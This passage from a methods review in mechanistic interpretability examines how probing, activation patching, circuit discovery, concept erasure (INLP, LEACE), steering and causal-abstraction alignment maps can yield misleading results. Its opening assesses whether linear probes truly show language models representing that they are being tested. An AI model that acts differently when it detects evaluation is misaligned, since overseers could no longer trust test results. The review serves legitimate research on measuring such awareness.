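The meaningless directions' average scores ranged from 70% to 116% of the published scores. Noël tested them with two prompt formats from Manek's code. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, they averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other, both above the published score of 0.190. For the smallest model, they averaged 0.148 in one format, well below the published score of 0.211, but 0.206 in the other. For three of the four models, the published score was at least two standard deviations above the meaningless directions' average in one format, but this was not true in both formats for any model. The published scores are therefore weak evidence that these models represent being tested, although a better set of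 test prompts might still show that they do. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises the same concern about linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, which may respond to the layout of benchmark questions rather than to the context.

### Choosing the best layer

Meaningless directions score well partly because the score is the maximum across layers. Suppose a probe is no better than chance at any of 30 layers, and the test set has 75 prompts of each class. The AUROC at each layer varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.047. If the layers were independent, the best of the 30 would average 0.60, about two standard deviations above chance. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the real inflation is smaller.

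Noël estimated that layer selection alone would produce about 30% of a typical score in Chaudhary and colleagues' study of 15 models. The study's conclusion still held after correcting for this. The correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, because the inflation was similar for small and large models.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a probe at every layer to predict whether a model's written reasoning would mention a hint planted in the question. They reported the AUROC of the layer that scored highest on the test set, which they acknowledge is optimistic. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the best probes scored 0.61 to 0.70 on test sets of roughly 130 to 165 prompts. The lowest of these scores is hard to distinguish from the best score that uninformative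 probes would reach by chance across that many layers. Their highest score on another benchmark, 0.98, is far too high to be explained by chance.

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on separate data and use the test set once. A researcher with too little data for this can repeat the whole search on shuffled labels and compare the best real result with the best result from each shuffle. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses such a test, repeating its entire selection procedure after exchanging labels within pairs.

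The position of the best layer can be even less reliable than its score. Manek reported that the best layer's relative depth changes as models grow. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer for a single model typically moved across 26% of the model's layers, and in the worst case across 83%.

Noël's own analysis shows how easily a criterion can change in response to a result. An early version required the trend to have the same sign in both halves of the data for 75% of the framings, but only 70% met this requirement. Noël then tested only the steepest quarter of the trends, with the threshold raised to 90%, and they passed. Noël discloses the change in the final paper and relies instead on the correlation between the halves.

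### What to corrupt and what to measure

Patching experiments involve similar choices. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested several of them on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) had traced this behavior to a set of *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that move information between word positions. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentence, restored one head's original output at a time, and counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

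They corrupted the second "John" by either replacing it with "Mary" or adding random noise to its word vector. They measured recovery as either the probability of "Mary" or the *logit difference*, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it converts scores to probabilities. The table shows how many of the known heads each of three combinations of corruption and metric found.

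| Type of head | In the circuit | Replacement, probability | Noise, probability | Replacement, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the answer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Detects the repeated name | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suppresses the repeated name | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Lowers the answer's score | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Continues repeated patterns | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With probability as the metric, replacement and noise each found six of the 13 heads, but not the same six.

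A metric can hide an effect, as probability did for the head that was detected with replacement only under logit difference. This head pushes the model away from the right answer, "Mary". After the replacement, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The head's effect was −0.022, almost three quarters of that probability, but it didn't count as important because the detection threshold was −0.027.

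If the model were choosing only between the two names, a fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 would lower the logit difference by about 1.3. The same reduction in logit difference would take a probability of 0.50 down to 0.21, an obvious drop. Noise left "Mary" with a probability of 0.13, so the head's effect on that probability could be larger.

Noise causes a different problem, because it puts the model in states that don't occur in training. On ordinary sentences, the heads that copy the answer direct 58% of their attention to "Mary". When the name is replaced, they show the same pattern with the names reversed, but when noise is added, they direct 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Noise also made one early head look harmful, although other evidence shows that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words where possible and measuring logit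 difference.

These choices affect a well-known claim about where models store facts. Meng and colleagues (2022) used noise and probability to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle layers, at the last word of the subject. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. Restoring five neighbouring layers together also gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. The layers may work together, but then the peak describes the group and not any single layer. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

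Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things rather than from error. Patching traces whatever information differs between the two runs, and that depends on which word is changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first two names instead of the repeated one, nearly every method found all three heads that copy the answer.

### What a circuit's score measures

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly performs a task. To test one, researchers disable, or *ablate*, everything outside it and measure how much of the model's behavior remains. For the task with John and Mary, this *faithfulness* is

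faithfulness = (logit difference with only the circuit) / (logit difference of the full model) × 100%

The original study reported a score of 87% for its circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable ablations. They varied whether to remove whole heads or single connections, and whether to replace an activation with its average or with its value on another sentence. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

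A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after computing its percentage of the full model's logit difference. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. In the real data, a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, and Miller and colleagues took the wide spread as a sign that the circuit fails on many individual sentences.

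In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) give a more benign explanation for the extreme values. They found that the worst scores usually come from sentences on which the full model's effect is close to zero, so the formula divides by a tiny number. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences. This explains the outliers but not the differences between ablation methods.

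A tiny network compiled from a known program helps explain those differences. The program reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and one of the network's connections carries only information about position. Zeroing that connection's activation destroys the information, so the connection seems necessary, but substituting the activation from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input. Both results are correct. Miller and colleagues found that three automatic search methods, which had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, recovered it perfectly when the search used the same kind of ablation as the answer key. A faithfulness score therefore has little meaning unless the paper says which ablation produced it.

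The choice between zero and mean ablation still affects results in newer work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that a standard ranking of GPT-2's backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, has an AUC of 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation.

### Finding the same circuit twice

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections at the usual level of detail, and testing each one separately is slow. Many researchers therefore use EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which estimates all the effects at once. It moves the input in K small steps from the corrupted version to the clean one and scores each value a on a connection by

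EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) × average of the gradients g_k

where g_k is the sensitivity of the output to that value at step k. The circuit consists of the connections with the largest total scores.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They compared circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit. The overlap averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks, which is equivalent to two circuits of 100 connections each sharing about 72. New datasets from the same source gave a higher overlap, 0.790. Resampling is supposed to imitate drawing new data, so this gap is unexpected, and 0.561 may overstate the instability.

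Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. For a Llama model completing year ranges, one variant's overlap with the median circuit was only 0.086. On the task with two names, the overlap fell to 0.071, but that figure means little because none of the circuits explained the behavior. They had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the sentences.

Better estimates can remove some of this variation. Wu and colleagues point out that EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, even if the connection's value changes almost entirely in one of them. Their method weights each gradient by the change that occurs in its step:

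CEAP score = Σ_k g_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

When Wu and colleagues resampled the data, circuits from this method overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image models become more stable with more data. The method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component only if it appears often enough across many random deletions of data, and it leaves doubtful components undecided.

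Some of the variation between wordings comes from the model itself. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates activate different circuits. In GPT-2, the templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. Averaging over templates then produces a mixture that may not describe how the model handles any one sentence, and more data can't fix this.

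Circuits with different connections may do the same thing, so a low overlap between two studies' circuits doesn't show that they found different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used words of different frequencies to extract 75 circuits that copy a repeated sequence in five Pythia models. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but those found with common words broadly worked on rare words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. *CircuitSteer* (2026) similarly found overlaps of 0.58 to 0.77 between circuits from resampled data, while the steering directions built from those circuits had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97.

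Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would at least describe a model the same way. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 and the task with two names, then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Fewer than half of the combinations produced a circuit. The median overlap between circuits was 4%, and 73% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement placed the behavior in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. Fixing the metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other setting, but 59% of pairs still led to different statements.

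Much of this disagreement came from circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, statements about layers alone differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random sets of connections. So the searches picked up some real structure, but two analysts could still easily contradict each other.

Mahale also argues that the circuits don't share a mechanism, because they agreed on which sentences they got right barely more often than chance. But a third of them had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right about half the time, which is what guessing between two names would achieve. Guesses wouldn't agree more often than chance even if the larger circuits all worked the same way.

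Stability across examples doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task, either. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that the circuit-finding method EAP-IG selects much the same heads and layers from one example of a task to the next. But its circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while its circuits overlapped with another method's for the same task by only 0.23. Disabling a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits for other tasks, because many of the components that EAP-IG selects consistently are ones the model needs for almost every task.

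## Does the model use what a probe can decode?

A probe can pass every check described so far and still pick up information that the network never uses. In the toy network with two hidden numbers, h2 held the number of the noun nearest the verb, and the output ignored it. Training does little to clear such information away. Suppose the output is w1h1 + w2h2 and training has brought w2 to 0. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to h2 is

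∂L/∂h2 = w2 × ∂L/∂output = 0

so gradient descent leaves the weights that compute h2 alone. A penalty on large weights would slowly shrink them. Without one, h2 keeps whatever it held by then, whether that came from the random starting weights or from earlier training on another task.

### Networks that had no use for the property

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both sentences are in the past tense. Because tense is the same in every pair, it can't help a network choose an answer. They built similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, is singular. They then probed each network for the property that was constant in its training data, using sentences where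 that property varies. For comparison, they also probed networks trained on random samples of the full dataset of the same size. The words that carry the property differed between the probes' training and test data, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising those words.

The table gives probe accuracy for one type of network, which averages its states over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

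| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Constant, without pretrained word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.8% |

Making the property useless lowered probe accuracy by no more than 2.6 points in any of the four types of network. Most of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on a different task. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 71%. Probes can also decode information from untrained networks, so even this remaining accuracy may not come from training.

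Holding tense constant also means that a network is never penalised for responding to it, which makes the test a little easy to pass. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, and inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" varied independently of the correct answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Shrinking the network's state from 600 units to 10 lowered the probe's accuracy but not the network's, so networks seem to retain unused information mainly when they have spare capacity.

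### Removing what the probe finds

If a network relies on a property, removing the property should hurt its performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT. They trained a linear probe and removed its direction w from every state h:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

That probe now gives the same output for every state, but a new probe may still decode the property from other directions. They therefore trained another probe, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always choosing the most common label. Each round of this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), removes one direction per label.

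Any damage to BERT's states might make it worse at predicting words, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before they removed any directions from its final layer.

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
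| Syntactic relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are easy to decode from BERT, yet it predicted words slightly better after losing information about them. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated (0.09) with how much removing a property hurt word prediction. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the phrase-boundary result shows that decodable information can be unimportant.

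It is safe to conclude only that BERT's final layer makes little use of phrase boundaries when the word it has to predict is visible in the input. BERT has little need of grammar in that case. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. Removing this information from middle layers lowered accuracy more.

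The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is stronger, because its errors are the kind that losing this information would be expected to cause. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, while removing random directions left it at 84%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT also began to predict verbs and nouns in place of grammatical words, such as "rotate" for "and".

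We can learn much less from the result for syntactic relations. BERT's states have only 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 directions leaves only 30.

### When removal damages something else

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this kind of removal can go wrong even when a property is perfectly decodable. Their argument works for a small example with four states, each made up of a number c for the concept and a number t for the network's task:

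| Concept | State (c, t) | State after removal |
|---|---|---|
| present | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| present | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| absent | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| absent | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The network's answer depends only on the sign of t. A probe could identify the concept every time from the sign of c, but many probes are also trained to keep their boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. A boundary based on c alone comes within 1 of two states, while one based on c + t stays at least 1.41 from all four. The probe therefore uses t as well. Removing its direction replaces t with (t − c)/2, and a second round of removal would leave nothing. After the first round, the network can no longer answer for two of the four states, and its answers now depend on the concept.

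Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on classifiers that had no reason to use the concept, because it had the same value throughout their training data. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of words like "nobody" and "never". When these words correlated with contradictions in the data used for removal, repeatedly removing the concept reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

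Stopping concept removal early can make a classifier rely more on the concept. In an artificial task where the concept was sentence length, Kumar and colleagues examined the classifier when its accuracy first dropped. At that point, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predictions by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

Comparing with random directions doesn't protect against this, because random directions rarely coincide with the feature that the task needs. Elazar and colleagues also ran a second control, in which they gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered almost fully for every property except syntactic relations, where it reached only 73.8%. But this control is lenient, since the same extra labels and retraining improved an undamaged BERT by three to four points. Data in which the concept and the task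 are uncorrelated would help more. The contradiction classifier didn't collapse on such data, although the artificial one eventually did.

### Erasure with a formula

*LEACE* (2023) replaced the series of probes with a single formula that makes the average state the same for every label. It proves that if these averages are equal, no linear probe can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, and that if they differ, some linear probe always can. In the study of reasoning types, subtracting each benchmark's average state made the averages equal and reduced the probe to chance.

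Many linear edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the states least, in mean squared distance:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the states, W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that covaries with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. To erase 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT's states, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left parts of speech slightly decodable.

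LEACE also removes the concept in the four-state example without changing the network's answers. The average state is (2, 0) with the concept and (−2, 0) without it, so LEACE changes only c. But if t were positive more often when the concept is present, the averages of t would differ too, and hiding the concept from every linear probe would require changing t. LEACE therefore avoids errors caused by how a probe places its boundary, but it can't separate two properties that are correlated in the data. A variant, SPLINCE, reduces the damage to the task by preserving the states' covariance with the task label.

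Equal averages also provide only a limited guarantee, even against linear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes equal averages overall from equal averages within each class of the task. If a concept raises some value by 1 in one class and lowers it by 1 in an equally common class, the overall averages match, but a probe trained within either class can decode the concept. The paper also notes that a linear score can have an AUROC above chance even when the averages match. For example, the scores −1, −1 and 2 have the same average as 0, 0 and 0, but a random score from the second group has a two-thirds chance of exceeding one from the first.

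### Amnesic probing with better tools

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment on BERT with both methods. The table shows the percentage word accuracy after removal, which was 94.1% before removal.

| Property | INLP | Random, same number | LEACE | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
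| Syntactic relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so by Elazar and colleagues' rule there was no evidence that BERT used those two. This reversed the original result for the 45 tags. INLP removed 765 directions for these tags, compared with 585 originally, because the number of rounds it needs depends partly on chance.

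With LEACE, targeted removal did more damage for all three properties. This still supports the original conclusion that BERT uses them, but the effects are much smaller. Removing syntactic relations lowers performance by 7 points instead of 85.

The size of the effect still depends on the removal method. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried mean projection, which removes the directions from each label's average state to the average of all the others. When syntactic relations were removed, word accuracy was 79.5% after mean projection and 86.8% after LEACE, although probes did equally badly after both. The results come from single runs on one model, so small differences between the two methods may not mean much.

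The random control has also become too weak. Removing only 12 to 45 random directions barely changes BERT's states. In the version with hidden words, the states after LEACE had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.93 with the originals, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 after random removal. The targeted edits were therefore larger, which could explain some of their effect. A fairer control would remove directions unrelated to the property while changing the states as much as LEACE does.

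### When removal does nothing

Removing a seemingly important part of a network sometimes has little effect. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said than Done*, studied units that respond mainly to one class of image in four image-recognition networks. Linear probes rank such units as the most important, but ablating them did little harm, and in some cases none. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity better predicted the damage. This makes sense, since setting a unit to zero changes little if it was already close to zero.

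A network may use a unit even if removing it does no harm, because other parts of the network can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed 1,209 factual statements. They compared how much an attention layer directly added to the logit of the model's answer with how much the logit fell after they ablated the layer. For middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the direct contribution that ablation removed. Sometimes a later attention layer added more than usual. Some later layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

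Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. The compensation varied widely from word to word and sometimes exceeded the loss, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

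Part of this compensation is a side effect of arithmetic. Before producing its output, a model divides its final state by a number S that is proportional to the state's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the state, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything else in the state counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling alone therefore offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that it offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect.

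They defend ablation on the grounds that heads differ greatly in importance, so partial compensation rarely hides the most important ones. This argument supports using ablation to search for large effects, but it gives much less support to a study that reports a small effect as evidence that something is unused.

Later layers of a network can also recover a property erased from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove information about 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. INLP removes only what a linear probe can decode, and later layers can make the remaining information linearly decodable again.

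*LEACE* therefore also tests erasure at every layer in turn, so that no layer receives parts of speech in linear form. For LLaMA 7B, an open language model from Meta, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure had no effect. This is good evidence that LLaMA uses parts of speech. For Pythia 12B, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits from predicting with word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only parts of speech should probably do better than that, so the erasure may have caused wider damage. A cruder erasure method raised the errors to 3.24 bits for LLaMA and 4.69 for Pythia, so here too the size of the effect depends partly on the method.

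### Steering against random directions

Instead of removing a direction, researchers can add one to a model's states while it generates text and see whether its behavior changes. This is called *steering*. Adding almost any large vector will change something, so they need to compare the vector's effect with the effects of random vectors of the same length.

Sahoo and colleagues did this in their study of reasoning types, in which each type came from a different benchmark. They took the difference between Qwen3-14B's average states for two types and added it while the model retried 15 questions that it had got wrong. It answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random vectors. Five of the random vectors did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives

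p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

The test was far too small to support Sahoo and colleagues' interpretation that the direction has no functional link to reasoning. With 15 questions, the two percentages correspond to 6 correct answers and an average of 4.75. With 20 random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the targeted vector had to beat all of them to be significant at the 5% level.

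If the model had an independent 31.7% chance of answering each question correctly with each random vector, the best of 20 vectors would typically yield 8 correct answers, so the targeted vector would need 9, or 60%, to pass. A vector that raised the model's accuracy to 50% would pass only about 29% of the time, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one. Using 1,000 random vectors would make the p-value more precise but wouldn't resolve this ambiguity, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few questions.

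The test also mainly measured whether the model's answers were correct, which is a poor guide to how it reasoned. When Sahoo and colleagues checked whether steering changed the type of reasoning, they found comparable effects for targeted and random vectors. In another test, they added two vectors at once, and the output became incoherent every time, whether the vectors were targeted or random. That intervention was too strong to show whether the direction matters.

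A significant result would also have been hard to interpret. Qwen's states have 5,120 dimensions, and a random vector mostly points in directions along which those states hardly vary. A vector that captured only the difference in format between two benchmarks might easily outperform a random one, possibly through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. Noël's control for test recognition is stricter because it randomly reversed the differences between paired prompts, so the resulting directions come from the model's real states.

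## Can causal abstraction match any algorithm to any network?

Removing or adding a direction can show that a network uses some piece of information. Researchers use causal abstraction to make the stronger claim that the network computes by a particular algorithm, and the evidence for that claim depends on the alignment map between the algorithm and the network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains this map, and like a probe, a trained map may itself perform part of the computation attributed to the network.

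### How DAS learns a map

A common test case is the *hierarchical equality* task. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first pair and the last pair are both matching or both non-matching. The answer is true for A A B B and A B C D, and false for A A B C. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. When Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS, they found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for this algorithm in a small network. They concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm".

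Each training example for DAS consists of a base input, a source input and a variable to swap. Suppose the base is A A B C, the source is D E F F, and the variable is the left relation. The base's left pair matches and its right pair doesn't, so its answer is "false". The source's left pair doesn't match. If the algorithm runs on the base with the source's value for the left relation, it treats neither pair as matching and outputs "true", which is the label for this example.

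DAS makes the same swap in the network by copying the coordinates that the alignment map φ reserves for the left relation, and then undoes φ with its inverse, φ⁻¹. The loss is

L = −Σ log p(y* | base input, swap)

where y* is the label, p is the probability that the network gives it, and the sum runs over all training examples. An example adds 0.11 to the loss if p is 0.9, and 2.30 if p is 0.1. The loss depends only on outputs after swaps. It doesn't check whether the reserved coordinates hold the left relation in a form that the network itself reads.

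The researcher decides beforehand how many coordinates each variable gets and what kind of function φ can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, compared three kinds:

| Alignment map | What φ does to the state | Where it can find a variable |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | In a group of neurons |
| Orthogonal | Rotates or reflects it | In a linear subspace |
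| Reversible network (RevNet) | Bends it without losing information | In non-linear features too |

Each layer of a RevNet splits its input into halves a and b and computes

a′ = a + F(b)
b′ = b + G(a′)

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(a′) from b′ gives back b, and subtracting F(b) from a′ gives back a. The map therefore stays reversible however complicated F and G are.

### When the map does the computing

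Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example of what a non-linear map can do. Let ℓ be the left relation and r the right relation, each +1 if its pair matches and −1 if it doesn't. The correct answer to the hierarchical equality task is ℓ × r. The algorithm stores ℓ and r and multiplies them. The network stores ℓ and the answer, a = ℓ × r, and outputs a. It doesn't store r separately, and it doesn't use the stored ℓ to produce its output.

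Now take the map φ(ℓ, a) = (ℓ, ℓ × a). Because ℓ × ℓ × r = r, this map turns the network's state into ℓ and r, exactly the two variables of the algorithm. Applying the same formula again reverses it. Swapping the left relation between the two inputs above gives:

| | Network's state (ℓ, a) | After φ (ℓ, r) |
|---|---|---|
| Base, A A B C | (+1, −1) | (+1, −1) |
| Source, D E F F | (−1, −1) | (−1, +1) |
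| Base after the swap | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) |

The network now outputs +1, or "true", as the algorithm predicts. The outputs also match for every other pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%. But a was −1 in both runs, so the swap can't have copied the +1 from either of them. The +1 came from the multiplication in φ⁻¹. The map carried out the algorithm's last step, which the network doesn't perform after this point.

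No rotation could have done this. Swapping along a single direction with components u₁ and u₂ changes a by

u₂ × (u₁ × difference in ℓ + u₂ × difference in a)

Here the two runs differ by 2 in ℓ and have the same a, so a changes by |2u₁u₂|, which is at most 1 because the direction has length 1. A rotation can therefore raise a from −1 to 0, but no higher.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable map almost always exists. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task, there is a reversible alignment map under which the two agree on every interchange intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

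1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different states. Transformers with random weights almost surely meet this condition if we ignore rounding.
3. At every layer, there is some state that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
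5. The network solves the task.

The map in the proof works like a lookup table. Countably many inputs can produce only countably many states at a layer, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can assign each state a unique number and store that number in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm.

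Suppose one state has the serial number 17 in every coordinate, and a swap replaces one of them with 42. No input produces this mixture, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused state. The two serial numbers identify the base and the source, which together determine what the algorithm would output after the swap. We can therefore define φ⁻¹ to send the mixture to a state from which the network gives that output. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Tiny changes to that state leave the output the same, so there are uncountably many such states, and each mixture can be sent to a different one.

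A map built this way contains the whole algorithm, so the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output.

The fifth assumption is necessary because some swaps change nothing. If the base and source are the same input, φ⁻¹ undoes φ, and the network gives its usual answer, right or wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't cover untrained networks that fail the task. It also can't be used to match the rule "agree with the nearest noun" to a network that conjugates verbs correctly, because the rule and the network give different answers even without a swap.

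But the construction for mixed states doesn't rely on the network being accurate. Randomly drawn base and source inputs are almost never identical, so a flexible enough map could still reach an IIA close to 100% on an untrained network that meets the other assumptions.

### Can training find such a map?

The theorem says that a map exists, not that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the hierarchical equality task with a network of three layers of 16 units, which solved the task with over 99% accuracy. They trained each map on 1.28 million interventions and tested it on new ones. They tried three algorithms, which differ in what they store before computing the answer:

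| What the algorithm stores | IIA with a rotation | IIA with a RevNet |
|---|---|---|
| Both relations | Much lower in the third layer | Near-perfect in every layer |
| The left relation | Much lower in the third layer | Near-perfect in every layer |
| A copy of the first object | About 50% | About 50% |

A researcher using rotations might conclude that the network represents the relations in its early layers and has merged them into an answer by the third layer. This difference between layers disappears if the researcher uses a RevNet instead.

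Sutter and colleagues then repeated the test on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm that stores both relations, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is the best of five runs, so it somewhat overstates the typical result. As training progressed, simpler maps also began to score well.

The main exception is the algorithm that copies the first object. To match it, a map must detect whether the source's first object is the same as the base's second, so the relations within each input aren't enough. The RevNet's IIA stayed below 55% even on its training data, but a RevNet trained on only 1,000 examples reached over 99% on those examples. Sutter and colleagues infer that the states contain the necessary information, but that the RevNet is too small to learn the complicated function in the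 proof. In line with this, they found that no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same state.

The trained network had nevertheless made the objects hard to tell apart. In its third layer, the closest states with different relations were about 45 times as far apart as the closest states with the same relations. In the raw input, the ratio was only about two. The RevNet's failure therefore reflects the network's having mostly discarded the objects' identity. But a larger RevNet might still succeed, so the failure doesn't rule out that the network uses the algorithm.

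### Language models that fail the task

The second experiment used Pythia language models and the task with two names, in which a model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver is the first or second name, then outputs the other name.

Sutter and colleagues used an eight-layer RevNet as the alignment map and found a perfect alignment between the algorithm and randomly initialised models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task, though less accurately than with the random ones. They suggest that the states of these small models become too similar late in training, making the necessary information harder for the map to extract.

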